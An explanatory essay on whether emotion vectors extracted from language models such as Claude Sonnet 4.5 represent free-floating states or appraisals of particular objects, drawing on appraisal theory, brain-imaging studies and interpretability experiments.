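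These replies are reasonable, but together they make the theory difficult to refute. Any feeling that seems to lack an object could result from an appraisal that was partial, unnoticed, or already over. To test the theory on such cases, researchers would need to detect the appraisal without relying on the person's report.

### Cause or ingredient?

Appraisal theorists also disagree about whether an appraisal causes an emotion or is part of it. In one common version of the theory, a mental process evaluates the bill, and its output then causes the changes in Mara's body, her readiness to act and her feelings. Lisa Feldman Barrett instead treats appraisals as descriptions of what an emotional experience is like, not as its causes.

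Ellsworth thinks the choice between treating appraisals as causes of emotion and treating them as ingredients of it is partly a false one, because they can be both. Nico Frijda pointed out that an ingredient is not automatically a cause, but water both causes a seed to become a plant and makes up most of the plant. She doesn't believe that people finish appraising before they have an emotion, because noticing that something is new already changes their heart rate, the direction of their attention and what they feel. Later appraisals change these further, and the changes affect how the person appraises the situation. She thinks that whether the first moment counts as an emotion or as preparation for one is a choice about words that no experiment could settle.

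The dispute affects how researchers should look for emotions in a system's internal activity. If appraisals only cause emotions, an evaluation of the bill could come early and a general state of anger later, and a researcher who measured only the later stage would miss the bill. If appraisals are parts of emotions, a measurement of anger that doesn't include the evaluation misses part of the anger. On Ellsworth's account, emotion is a changing process, so any single measurement would capture only one moment of it.

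### Appraisals and valence in the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to find out which of these descriptions best matches patterns of human brain activity, using methods similar to those researchers now use on language models.

In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) scanned 22 people as they read 200 short stories, ten for each of twenty emotions. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear, keeps her waiting at the airport for two nights and refuses to compensate her. The readers were working out what each character felt, so the study concerns how people represent someone else's emotion. Other volunteers had rated the stories on valence and arousal, on six basic emotions such as anger and fear, and on 38 appraisal features, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally.

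A classifier that used only the ratings on the 38 appraisal features picked the right emotion out of twenty for 57 per cent of the stories, compared with 65 per cent for people and 5 per cent for guessing. Classifiers that used ratings of basic emotions did somewhat worse, and those that used valence and arousal did much worse.

For every pair of emotions, Skerry and Saxe then measured how much the patterns of brain activity differed and how much the ratings differed. A higher correlation between these two differences means that the ratings better match the brain region's activity. In a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about other minds, the average correlation was 0.08 for the appraisal features, 0.06 for valence and arousal, 0.05 for the basic emotions and 0.02 for the words in the stories. In a neighbouring region, the first three were in the same order, with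 slightly lower correlations. These correlations are small, partly because scans of individual people are noisy, but the advantage of the appraisal features was statistically reliable in both regions.

A commentary published with the study, *Neuropsychology* (2015), concluded that people attribute emotions using a large number of abstract features. "Large" may be too strong, because a reduced set of ten features matched the brain activity almost as well as all 38. It is safer to conclude that people use more than valence and arousal.

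The study does not show that these regions represent what each emotion was about. Skerry and Saxe averaged the stories for each emotion before comparing the patterns, which removed details specific to one story, such as Caitlin's luggage. They also point out that a flat list of features omits the structure of events. For example, eating a whole cake and then vowing to stick to a diet has the same elements as making the vow and then eating the cake, but it leads to a different emotion.

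Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014) looked for a more general code in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*. In the same session, they showed 16 people 128 pictures and gave them 100 small doses of sweet, sour, salty, bitter or tasteless liquid. The participants rated how positive and how negative each one was. The researchers asked whether experiences with similar ratings produced similar patterns of brain activity.

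In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, patterns of activity were similar for pleasant things even across senses. The pattern for a pleasant picture was more like the pattern for a pleasant taste than the one for an unpleasant taste. Patterns from other participants' responses to pictures could also predict a person's responses to tastes, but only slightly better than chance, with about 54 per cent accuracy against 50. Averaging activity across the region would have hidden the difference between good and bad, because most of its valence-sensitive parts became more active for both good and bad pictures.

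Activity in a part of the temporal lobe that helps people recognise objects also reflected the valence of pictures and tastes, but there the two codes had nothing detectable in common. Activity in this area predicted which picture someone was looking at with 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for the orbitofrontal cortex. So the brain appears to have a general code for good and bad as well as codes specific to one sense, and to keep most of the information about the object outside the area that holds the general code.

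Not every study has found the general code. *Representations of modality specific affective processing*, which used pictures and sounds, found valence codes within each sense but none shared between them. A later experiment, *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, found both sense-specific and shared codes in the frontal cortex when people judged the value of things they saw and heard.

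A code can be specific to taste without being specific to an object. It could signal that something tastes bad without distinguishing quinine from salt. Chikazoe and colleagues also presented one thing at a time, so a general signal for "bad" and a separate signal for "quinine" would have been enough to represent every trial. The brain would need to track which thing was bad if someone tasted sugar while looking at something revolting, but no trial combined the two.

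## What do contrastive methods keep, and what do they average away?

Skerry and Saxe averaged over ten stories for each emotion, which removed details like Caitlin's luggage. Researchers who extract emotion vectors from language models often average over many more stories to find what stories about fear, for example, have in common. How much of an appraisal remains depends on which stories they use and what they subtract.

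### From stories to a vector

Barenholtz traces the practice of finding a direction by subtraction to work on fixed word vectors that began in 2013. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues named a family of such methods for language models "representation engineering". Emotions were a small part of their study, but Sofroniew and colleagues credit Zou's team with finding directions for several emotions and showing that steering a model with these directions could change how often it refused requests.

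Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories of about a paragraph each for each of 171 emotion words and each of 100 topics, such as "A tenant receives an eviction notice". This gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. Each story had to follow a character who was feeling the emotion, without using the emotion word or any direct synonym, so the model had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and surroundings.

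The researchers checked a sample by hand. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude write a new set of stories, equal in size to the first. Hollowell read 300 of them, and all but two clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of those two, a character who should have been perplexed seemed guilty instead.

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues ran the model on every story and recorded its activations. They ignored the first 49 tokens, since the emotion might not be apparent yet, and averaged the activations over the rest of each story. For each emotion, they then averaged over all its stories and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. They did this at each layer, but most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

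The last step removes patterns unrelated to emotion. The researchers generated emotionless dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, and ran a principal component analysis on the model's activations for them. This analysis finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. From every emotion vector, the researchers removed enough of these directions to cover half the variation in the neutral dialogues. This made the readings less noisy but did not change the broad findings. In Hollowell's replication, this step removed 18 per cent of the variance in the raw vectors.

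Smaller versions of the recipe are already in use. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal testimony, applied one to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 23 emotions, 25 topics and five stories for each pair of emotion and topic.

### What the averaging cancels

Suppose h is a model's average activation for stories in which someone feels emotion e about object x. We can always split it into four parts:

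h = m + sₑ + oₓ + iₑₓ

Here m is the average over all the stories, sₑ is the difference the emotion makes, averaged over every object, and oₓ is the difference the object makes, averaged over every emotion. The interaction, iₑₓ, is what remains. For fear of a dog, it is what the activation contains beyond the separate contributions of fear and dogs.

Each of the last three terms is a departure from an average, so the object terms sum to zero over all objects, as do the interactions for any one emotion. If every emotion occurs equally often with every object, the average for fear is therefore m + s_fear. The emotion terms also sum to zero over all emotions, so the overall average is m. Subtracting m from the average for fear leaves s_fear, the "afraid" vector before the final cleaning.

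A small example has two emotions, two objects and activations of only three numbers:

| | Dog | Landlord | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | (7, 6, 6) | (7, 4, 4) | (7, 5, 5) |
| Angry | (3, 6, 4) | (3, 4, 6) | (3, 5, 5) |

The first number depends only on the emotion and the second only on the object. The third depends on how they combine. It is 6 for fear of the dog and anger at the landlord, and 4 for the other two pairings. The average of all four activations is (5, 5, 5), so the "afraid" vector is (2, 0, 0) and the "angry" vector is (−2, 0, 0), and neither contains any information about the dog or the landlord. A real model would mix all three kinds of information across thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic would be the same.

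The result would have been the same if the third number had been 105 and −95 instead of 6 and 4. So an "afraid" vector without an object is not evidence that the model ignores objects when it represents fear, because the method would produce such a vector whether or not the model represented them.

The interaction matters most when a text contains several emotions. If a model only added up the contributions of anger, relief, the bill and the scan, Mara's original story and the version with the objects swapped would give the same total. An interaction term could distinguish them, but the averaging cancels that term.

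A model might also track which emotion goes with which object by position, adding anger at the word "bill" and relief at the word "scan". The vector would not preserve this either, because the researchers first average over the tokens of each story. Measuring the vector's activation word by word might still reveal the pairing, but that depends on when the vector becomes active.

### When typical objects leak in

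The cancellation depends on how the stories are balanced across objects. If three quarters of the fear stories are about the dog and three quarters of the anger stories are about the landlord, the average for fear is (7, 5.5, 5.5) and the average for anger is (3, 4.5, 5.5). The "afraid" vector is then (2, 0.5, 0), which includes some of the dog. When we multiply and add as before, an angry story about the dog gets a fear reading of 9 and one about the landlord gets 8, although neither contains any fear. The interaction still cancels here, but only because the dog's share of the fear stories equals the landlord's share of the anger stories. If the anger stories were split evenly between the two objects instead, the vector would include some of the interaction as well.

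In the stories that Sofroniew and colleagues used, each topic occurs twelve times with every emotion, so the topics are perfectly balanced. Minor details are probably close to balanced too. In the published sample stories, which cover twelve emotions, a man called Marcus appears under seven, from desperate to calm, so any effect of his name on the activations should mostly cancel out.

The objects of the emotions vary with the emotion, because the model chose them to suit it. Two of the sample stories are about people who planted a tree that is now gone. Chen planted hers in the year her brother was seriously ill, and she is happy about his recovery. Thomas planted his with a friend who later died. He had stopped visiting the tree, and he feels guilty about a broken promise. Across 1,200 stories, broken promises will be far more common in the guilt stories than in the happiness stories.

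There are some signs that the vectors also picked up what emotions are typically about. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated which tokens each vector makes more likely when the model converts it directly into predictions. For "desperate", the top five include "urgent" and "bankrupt". Bankruptcy is a typical thing to be desperate about, though "bankrupt" may also just be part of what the word "desperate" suggests.

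Averaging does seem to have removed the plots of individual stories. When the researchers steered the model with each of twelve vectors and asked it "What just happened?", it did not describe events from the stories and usually replied that it had no context. When they had it complete "He feels" while steering with "nervous", it described a man waiting for a doctor to speak. The doctor could be an object that the vector carried over from the stories, or a detail the model added itself once it was writing about a nervous man.

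*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* has a less balanced design, with only nine stories per emotion, too few to pair every emotion with a hundred topics. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) used neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express each emotion, which should keep the subject matter more constant than letting a model write freely. The resulting patterns matched those from eight collections of other texts well, including tweets and German plays, but the researchers fitted a linear map between the two sets of patterns, which makes agreement easier to reach.

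### Danger stays in the vector

Even perfect balance would leave some evaluative content. A writer can make someone afraid of a birthday cake, but only by making the cake seem dangerous. Danger is the formal object of fear, so it appears in nearly every fear story. Averaging keeps it as part of s_fear because it goes with the emotion rather than with a particular object, such as the dog or the landlord.

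Every fear story also has a frightened character. Let c be what the character's state of fear contributes to the activation, and let d be what the danger contributes. We can recover only their sum from the averages. In the example above, the vector (2, 0, 0) could come entirely from the state, entirely from the danger, or half from each. More fear stories or more varied objects would not help, because c and d would still both be in every story. The contrast therefore cannot separate a free-floating state of fear from an appraisal that something or other is dangerous.

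A defender of the state view could object that the topics do separate how the character feels from how bad the event is. Twelve of the stories have somebody calm about an eviction notice, and another twelve have somebody happy about one. The notice's general contribution is the same for all emotions, so the subtraction removes it and should leave how the character feels.

This is a good point about events, but appraisals concern what an event means for a particular person, and the stories change that meaning to fit the emotion. In one of the "calm" samples, Marcus learns that a flood has cancelled his surprise party and says "that works out fine", because he has three reports to finish. In one of the "happy" samples, an inventor is delighted to discover that somebody else has already patented his garden sensor, because it gives him an excuse not to sink the family's savings into making it.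 The writer has kept the topic but changed the appraisal, so subtracting the topic still leaves the feeling and the appraisal together.

Some stories have no clear appraisal. In one of the "afraid" samples, the narrator shows a new colleague around with a tight chest and a muddle of folders, but never says what the threat is. A set of such stories might isolate something closer to a bare state of fear, but the averaging pools them with stories that have a specific threat, such as an accusing letter hidden in a second-hand novel or a rival scientist who might allege theft.

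The vector also keeps bodily symptoms, since the prompt called for them, and anything else that fear stories share but stories in general do not, such as hesitation or short sentences. Calling it a vector for "being afraid" or for "danger" singles out one of these shared features, and nothing in the extraction justifies choosing that one over the others.

Cases like Mara's unopened bill, where a character has been wronged but isn't angry, would help. The stories include none because the prompt always asked for a character who was feeling the emotion.

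### How much of this is valence?

Alternatively, the vectors may contain very little of either kind of information and mostly record whether a story is pleasant or unpleasant. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the 171 vectors to see how they differ. The first component accounts for 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15 per cent and runs from serene and reflective emotions to angry or playful ones.

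For the 45 emotion words that also appear in an older set of human ratings, positions on the first component correlate with valence at r = 0.81, and positions on the second correlate with arousal at r = 0.66. The valence ratings therefore account for about 66 per cent of the variation in the words' positions on the first component, and the arousal ratings account for about 44 per cent on the second.

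Replications in open models mostly agree about valence and disagree about arousal. Hollowell followed the original procedure as closely as possible on Gemma-2-27B, a base model, meaning one that has had no training as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* tested two smaller models, each on stories by both of them, and reports the best result from any layer. These are the correlations with human ratings:

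| Model tested | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the high figure, because it appeared only in later layers and only with all 171 emotions. For the two smaller models, arousal depended more on who wrote the stories than on which model processed them. This is direct evidence that the choice of stories affects what the vectors contain, even when the prompt is the same.

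The pattern also appears in text that people wrote. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to identify the emotions in Reddit comments and measured how easily a classifier could tell apart the activations for each pair of emotions. The resulting map of emotions matched human ratings of valence and arousal reliably in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. However, they built the map only from comments that the model had labelled correctly, and each model labelled fewer than one in five correctly.

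None of this requires much understanding of the stories. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the geometry "particularly surprising", and expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show something similar. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text.) Hollowell tested a version of this using only the fixed vectors that Gemma looks up for each token, before any layer has used the context. Families of similar emotions were already recognisable. The correlation with valence was 0.48, but with arousal it was only 0.18, so the model's later processing seems to add most of the arousal and a good part of the valence.

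Barenholtz also found that comparing the fixed vector for an emotion word with those for the other emotion words, without using any stories, achieved a substantial share of the success that averaging over stories had in identifying emotions.

Finding a valence axis does not show that the emotions' objects have cancelled out, because one can appear even when a study makes no attempt to balance them. For *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one story for each of nine emotions and had a model paraphrase each story fifty times. Averaging over the paraphrases removes differences in wording but leaves the plot, so each emotion keeps its own object. Even so, the main component of the nine averages scored a randomly chosen positive film review higher than a randomly chosen negative one 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as a classifier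 trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

The vectors capture more than valence, though. The two main components of Claude's vectors together account for only 41 per cent of the variance. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, "angry" and "afraid" went into different ones, although both are unpleasant and intense. "Guilty" and "sad" went into the same cluster. In the broken watch example, Smith and Ellsworth's theory distinguishes anger, guilt and sadness by who or what was responsible, so the clusters reflect that dimension only in part. The vectors for guilt and sadness may still differ, because ten clusters are coarse for 171 words.

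Some of the unexplained variance must be noise or leftover story content. Choi and Weber found that the differences between emotions were spread thinly over many dimensions, which they say fits a large amount of noise with a few meaningful patterns. Hollowell found that about a third of the cluster assignments changed when the clustering algorithm started from a different random point. The valence axis is the most secure finding about the geometry, but it helps least in choosing between the state view and the appraisal view, because a general mood and a negative evaluation of a particular bill can both be unpleasant.

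### Detecting emotion and identifying it

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) argues that language models detect that a text is emotional in a different way from how they identify which emotion it contains. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes for eight emotions without using any emotion words. In one, a kitchen table is set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph and a small urn across from it. Each emotion had scenes on three subjects, so grief could follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship.

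Keeman trained linear probes on six models with one to nine billion parameters and measured their performance by AUROC, which for detection is the chance that a probe scores a random emotional text higher than a random neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. Using activations from the first 40 per cent of the layers, the probes distinguished the scenes from neutral texts on the same subjects almost perfectly in all six models. They also rejected all 24 neutral texts that were as detailed as the scenes, so they were not just responding to vivid writing.

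Identifying which of the eight emotions a scene showed was slightly harder. Scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, compared with almost exactly 1 for a different set of texts that did contain emotion words. The drop was largest in the smallest models. (Keeman gives the level of chance here as 12.5 per cent, which would be right for accuracy but not for AUROC.)

Keeman concludes that detection does not depend on keywords but that identification partly does. The experiment shows that detection isn't just a search for words like "devastated", but it could still rely on vocabulary more generally. Words like "urn" and "untouched" can suggest grief without naming it, and the fixed word vectors that Barenholtz used passed a similar test.

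The causal evidence for two separate mechanisms is weaker. Keeman patched activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of the scenes. Patches from a text about a different emotion succeeded in all 17 cases, more often than patches from a text about the same emotion. Keeman concludes that a patch signals only that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the emotion from the scene. But Keeman counts a patch as successful if it shifts the model's answer towards the emotion of the patched-in text. So a patch from a text about rage made the model's answer for a grief scene more like rage, which suggests that the patch did carry the specific emotion.

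Keeman also tested whether scenes about the same emotion resemble each other across subjects, which would show that the models were not just grouping them by subject. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. But with only four scenes per subject, the tests had at most a 40 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size observed, so the question remains open.

If models have a general signal that something emotionally significant is happening, little of it should be in the emotion vectors. Stories about fear, grief and joy would all produce it, so subtracting m, the average over all emotions, would remove it. Comparing emotional texts with neutral ones, as Keeman did, would keep it. Two researchers could therefore both use methods they call contrastive and get quite different "fear" directions, with the one based on neutral texts also responding to other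 emotional events, such as weddings.

### When averaging is the right method

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret each vector as the "broad concept of a particular emotion", which generalises across the contexts it might be linked to. They were not trying to find what an emotion is about, so averaging away the objects is correct for their purpose. If the "afraid" vector differed between fear of a dog and fear of a landlord, it would not represent what the two fears have in common.

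A general vector also has practical advantages. The researchers suggest monitoring deployed models for strong activation of vectors such as "desperate". Nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong during a task, so a detector that worked only for desperation about deadlines would miss most of the cases it was meant to catch. And on Deonna and Teroni's account, an attitude without its content is a real part of an emotion, so it is reasonable to look for one.

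This defence works if researchers claim only to have found a general concept. It doesn't justify claiming that the model's representation of fear has no object, because the averaging would have removed the object anyway. To test that claim, they would have to keep the activations for each pairing of emotion and object separate, as a crossed design does, and check for an interaction between the two.

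## Do emotion vectors track people, objects or the passage being read?

Averaging removes the particular object from an emotion vector, but the vector's readings could still track an object. The anger reading might rise whenever a story returns to Mara's bill and fall when it moves to her scan. It might instead rise whenever the story returns to Mara, or wherever the wording is angry. Sofroniew and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on this, because they measured the readings word by word through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

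Many of these readings come from the colon after the label "Assistant". At that point the model has processed the user's whole message and is about to predict the first word of its reply.

### Identical words in different contexts

In one pair of prompts, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The prompts are otherwise identical. The couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow with their closest friends and live music, and the user asks what to do. In the early layers, the reading for "happy" differed between the prompts mainly at "hard" or "good" and very little in the text about the party. In later layers, the difference continued into that text. It was largest at "throwing", shrank over the following words, and was large again at the colon.

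On the state view, a mood may have spread from the marriage to whatever the user mentions next, much as the students' sadness about one event spread to their lives in general. On the appraisal view, the model may be evaluating the party, which means something different to a couple in trouble. The prompts can't separate these explanations because everything after "hard" or "good" concerns the marriage. Adding a sentence about something unrelated, such as a dripping tap, would help. A lower reading at the tap as well would suggest a mood, while a lower reading only at the party would suggest an evaluation of the party.

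The Tylenol prompts have the same structure, with a cheerful user whose pain has gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Sofroniew and colleagues found no clear difference in the early layers at the digit that differs. The reading for "terrified" differed only in later layers, which can combine the number with the rest of the message. They also tried a plainer prompt in which the user only reports taking some amount of Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

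To produce this result, the model has to work out what 8,000 milligrams of this drug would do to a person, which is an appraisal of danger in the ordinary sense. The number alone isn't frightening, since 8,000 milligrams of sugar is about two teaspoons. The researchers describe the reading in similar terms, as the model's assessment of the situation.

Researchers could test whether the reading also depends on what is dangerous by writing two prompts about the same two painkillers, one taken in a safe amount and the other in an overdose, and swapping the doses between the prompts. Each prompt would contain one danger, so a general danger signal would be about equally strong in both. If the reading followed the overdose from one drug to the other, that would be evidence that it helps to track a particular object.

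The choice of layer can also change the answer. When a user wrote that they were "not feeling" some emotion, the reading at the emotion word was as high in the early layers as when the user was feeling it, but fell almost to zero by the late layers. A researcher who looked only at the early layers would detect an emotion the user had said they didn't feel.

### Whose emotion is it?

The 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions come closest to a test of binding. When the text referred back to the calm friend as "her", the reading for calm was still low in the early layers and rose only in the later ones. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model binds emotions to entities and retrieves them when the text mentions those entities again.

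The "calm" vector doesn't identify the friend, since it would become active for anyone calm. The researchers know whose calm it is from the word at which the vector's activation rises. Objects could be tracked the same way. Suppose a story says that Mara is furious about the bill but relieved about the scan, and that she put the bill and the letter about the scan in a drawer. If the anger vector became active again at the second "bill" and the relief vector at the second "scan", the vectors would be helping to record what each emotion was about, even though neither specifies an object on its own. Researchers could test this by running the existing vectors on new sentences.

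Even a positive result would need a further control, because people can also be the objects of emotions. If Mara is angry at Tom, the anger reading might return at "Tom" as well as at "Mara". It would then not distinguish the person who is angry from the person she is angry at. The 16 scenarios can't rule this out, because they state only that each person has an emotion, not that it is directed at anyone.

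In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended. Readings at the punctuation ending the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon. The reading for "loving" rose substantially between the two points in all eight prompts.

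They then let the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The readings at the colon correlated with the average readings over the reply at r = 0.87, compared with r = 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. In other words, the colon accounted for about 76 per cent of the variation in the reply's readings, and the end of the user's message for about 35 per cent. (If all three correlations came from the same set of readings, the two positions together would predict the reply almost perfectly, so the 0.11 may come from a different selection of emotions.)

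In the cryptocurrency example, the user seems pleased with an investment, but the Assistant's reply begins by expressing concern about it. Goldenberg and Gross consider this kind of flexibility central to appraisal, since one event can frighten one person and excite another. But the high correlation with the reply also has a simpler explanation. The model may be preparing the tone of its next sentence, and a concerned tone doesn't require the emotion vector to contain anything about cryptocurrency.

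### The speaker and the listener

If the readings switch to the Assistant's emotion at the start of a reply, the model must represent the user's emotion in some other way. To look for it, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They then calculated four directions for every emotion, one for each combination of which speaker had the emotion and whose turns it was measured in.

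The four directions were essentially two, one for the current speaker's anger and one for the listener's. Each was much the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, and the two were nearly orthogonal.

Two directions are orthogonal if their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Adding any amount of one direction to an activation doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other. A model that uses orthogonal directions for the speaker's and listener's emotions can therefore represent an angry speaker and a calm listener at the same token without interference between the two.

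Suppose Mara rings the electricity company to complain about a bill. While she is talking, the model represents her anger along the speaker direction. When the clerk answers, the model represents Mara's anger along the listener direction, although she is just as angry and the bill hasn't changed. These directions therefore encode a role in the conversation rather than a fixed identity. Replacing the labels for the two participants with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave very similar directions, and the researchers found none reserved for the Assistant.

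We can't tell from the role what the anger is about. Mara could be angry at the clerk, at the company, or at the new tenant for not opening an account, and in each case she would be an angry listener while the clerk was speaking. These directions also come from averaging over dialogues on many topics, which would remove most information about particular objects.

Steering suggests that the listener directions also represent how the current speaker would react to the other speaker's emotion. The researchers gave the model a bare greeting and added the direction for another speaker's emotion. With "afraid", the model told the user they were safe, and with "angry", it apologised. The direction for another speaker's anger was most similar to the directions for the current speaker being sorry, guilty and docile, with similarities between 0.33 and 0.36 (0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical).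 For another speaker's fear, the nearest directions included "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "paranoid" and "afraid".

An apology is addressed to someone, so a listener direction may represent a minimal object, roughly "the person I am talking to", but it doesn't represent what the apology is for. The evidence is also uneven, because some steered replies made little sense. When steered with the direction for another speaker's calm, for example, the model started complaining about people who call themselves "just friends". The researchers also warn that the similarities may partly reflect how a model wrote the dialogues, since it may have written more convincing exchanges when the two emotions suited each other.

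### The search for a lasting state

Mara would probably still be angry if she stopped talking about the bill and gave someone directions to the station. Goldenberg and Gross note that human emotions typically last longer than a reflex but not as long as a mood. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a probe that would detect a character's emotion at every token, even when the character was talking about something unrelated.

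The researchers collected texts in which a preamble states how a character feels and the character then speaks. In one, Cameron is desperate after missing a promotion that would have helped pay medical bills, but discusses the news calmly with a colleague. Using texts from five conditions, they trained a single linear probe on the characters' words to choose among 15 emotions. They tested it on the 10 per cent of the data they had held out, where random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

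| What the character does after the preamble | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 39% |
| Writes a story that conveys a different emotion | 76% |
| Discusses someone else's different emotion | 83% |

The probe did badly on ordinary documents, despite these apparently successful results. The passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion, and the readings were very low overall. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training data.

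The way the researchers made the data supports this suspicion. In four of the conditions, a model that had been told the true emotion wrote the character's words. For hidden emotions, it was told not to include any hints, but the plot or wording may still have revealed the emotion. For the neutral topics, the researchers used conversations that were already unemotional and generated only the preamble. Accuracy in that condition was about half as high but still almost six times chance, so some information from the preamble probably did reach the later words.

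The failure on ordinary documents is harder to interpret, because a probe for unexpressed emotions should sometimes respond to passages with no visible emotion. Hollowell also found that a vector's highest reading can be a poor guide to what it represents. At least 52 per cent of the emotion vectors in the Gemma replication peaked on tokens that don't express a concept of their own. Even when a document contained the vector's emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. Still, those vectors generally responded to emotionally relevant stretches of text, and the mixed probe did not. The probe's very low readings are another reason to doubt that it detected a lasting state.

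The texts with hidden emotions also yielded a separate set of vectors. The anger vector in this set responded to lines such as "I am not angry" in situations where anger would be natural, rather than to angry people who keep quiet about it. In one steering test, a character called David has received a death threat over a debt. He says he is afraid without steering, but says he isn't afraid of anything when the researchers add the vector for hidden fear. The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors because they represent the act of not showing an emotion more than the emotion underneath.

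### Could the model store an emotion and look it up?

A model can remember Mara's anger without representing it at every token. For each token, attention stores a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which contains the information they retrieve. The model could store information about the anger in the keys and values for the sentence where she opens the bill, and retrieve it when she next picks up the phone. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a lasting emotional state, if the model has one, is probably stored this way or in a nonlinear code that their probes would miss.

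The two-person scenarios fit this suggestion, because the friend's calm returned only when the text mentioned her again. The researchers add that people may expect a continuously active state because brains keep information available through ongoing activity instead of looking it up.

Berg and Kaiser provide more direct evidence that stored keys and values can carry valence. Steering still had its hidden effect on which zone a model chose when the turns about the zone contained only its label and an empty reply. Steering also left most models' word-for-word recall of the passages largely intact, so corrupted memory of the text probably didn't cause the effect.

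When the model and another visitor, Maya, had both been to the zones in the same conversation, the stored valence was slightly sensitive to the visitor. Steering the model's own visits affected its own choice somewhat more, and steering Maya's visits affected its prediction of her choice more. But Berg and Kaiser put the valence there themselves, so although their experiment shows that this kind of storage can influence a model, it doesn't show that a model would store Mara's anger the same way when it reads about her.

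If models retrieve emotions like this, a researcher might find an emotion's object by tracing where the information came from. For example, they might trace an anger reading to the keys and values at the word "bill". That source could still be a cause of the anger rather than its object, or just part of the sentence that mentioned the anger.

Goldenberg and Gross want evidence of a sustained change in processing, so a store that the model reads from occasionally would probably not satisfy them. But their objection is about whether the model has functional emotions. A learned concept of fear could still be part of how the model represents that Mara is afraid of something in particular.

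### Testing the two views

In their summary for general readers, Sofroniew and colleagues describe emotion vectors as mainly "local", meaning that they encode the emotional content most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. While Claude writes a story, for instance, the vectors may track a character's emotions and then return to Claude's own at the end.

This counts against a strong version of the state view, in which an emotion vector tracks one character's continuing condition. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which the vector encodes whichever emotional condition matters at that point in the text. Testing the appraisal view requires different evidence, about whether the representation changes with the emotion's object.

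| Experiment | Whose emotions differ? | What could the emotions be about? |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol | Nobody's explicitly: the user is cheerful in both versions | The same drug at two doses |
| Anniversary | The same user's, in two versions | The same party, after a hard or good period |
| Two people | Two people's, in one text | The design doesn't specify an object |
| User and Assistant | Two speakers', in one conversation | The same situation for both |
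| Speaker and listener | Two speakers', over many dialogues | Many things, averaged together |

None of these experiments gives one person different emotions about different things and then swaps the things. The user and Assistant prompts come closest, since they compare two responses to the same situation, but a full test would also keep the same person throughout, as Mara's two stories do.

The Tylenol result could also reflect the Assistant's fear instead of a general appraisal of danger. Researchers could test this by putting the overdose in a story that continues with characters who never learn of it. If the reading for "terrified" stayed high although no character was frightened, the vector would seem much more likely to represent danger than a frightened person.

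### Anger at a request and surprise at a missing file

Sofroniew and colleagues also searched more than 6,000 transcripts from model evaluations for revealing cases. For each vector, they ranked the transcripts by the vector's average reading on the Assistant's words and examined the top fifty. The examples they describe show what can occur alongside a high reading, but not how often it does.

In one transcript, a user describes a mobile puzzle game with chance-based features and asks for features that will "maximize engagement" among a group of heavy-spending players aged 18 to 29 with lower incomes. The anger reading is high while the model reasons that the request is concerning and lists ways such features could exploit people with gambling problems. It is somewhat lower during the refusal, and much lower when the Assistant offers to help with something else.

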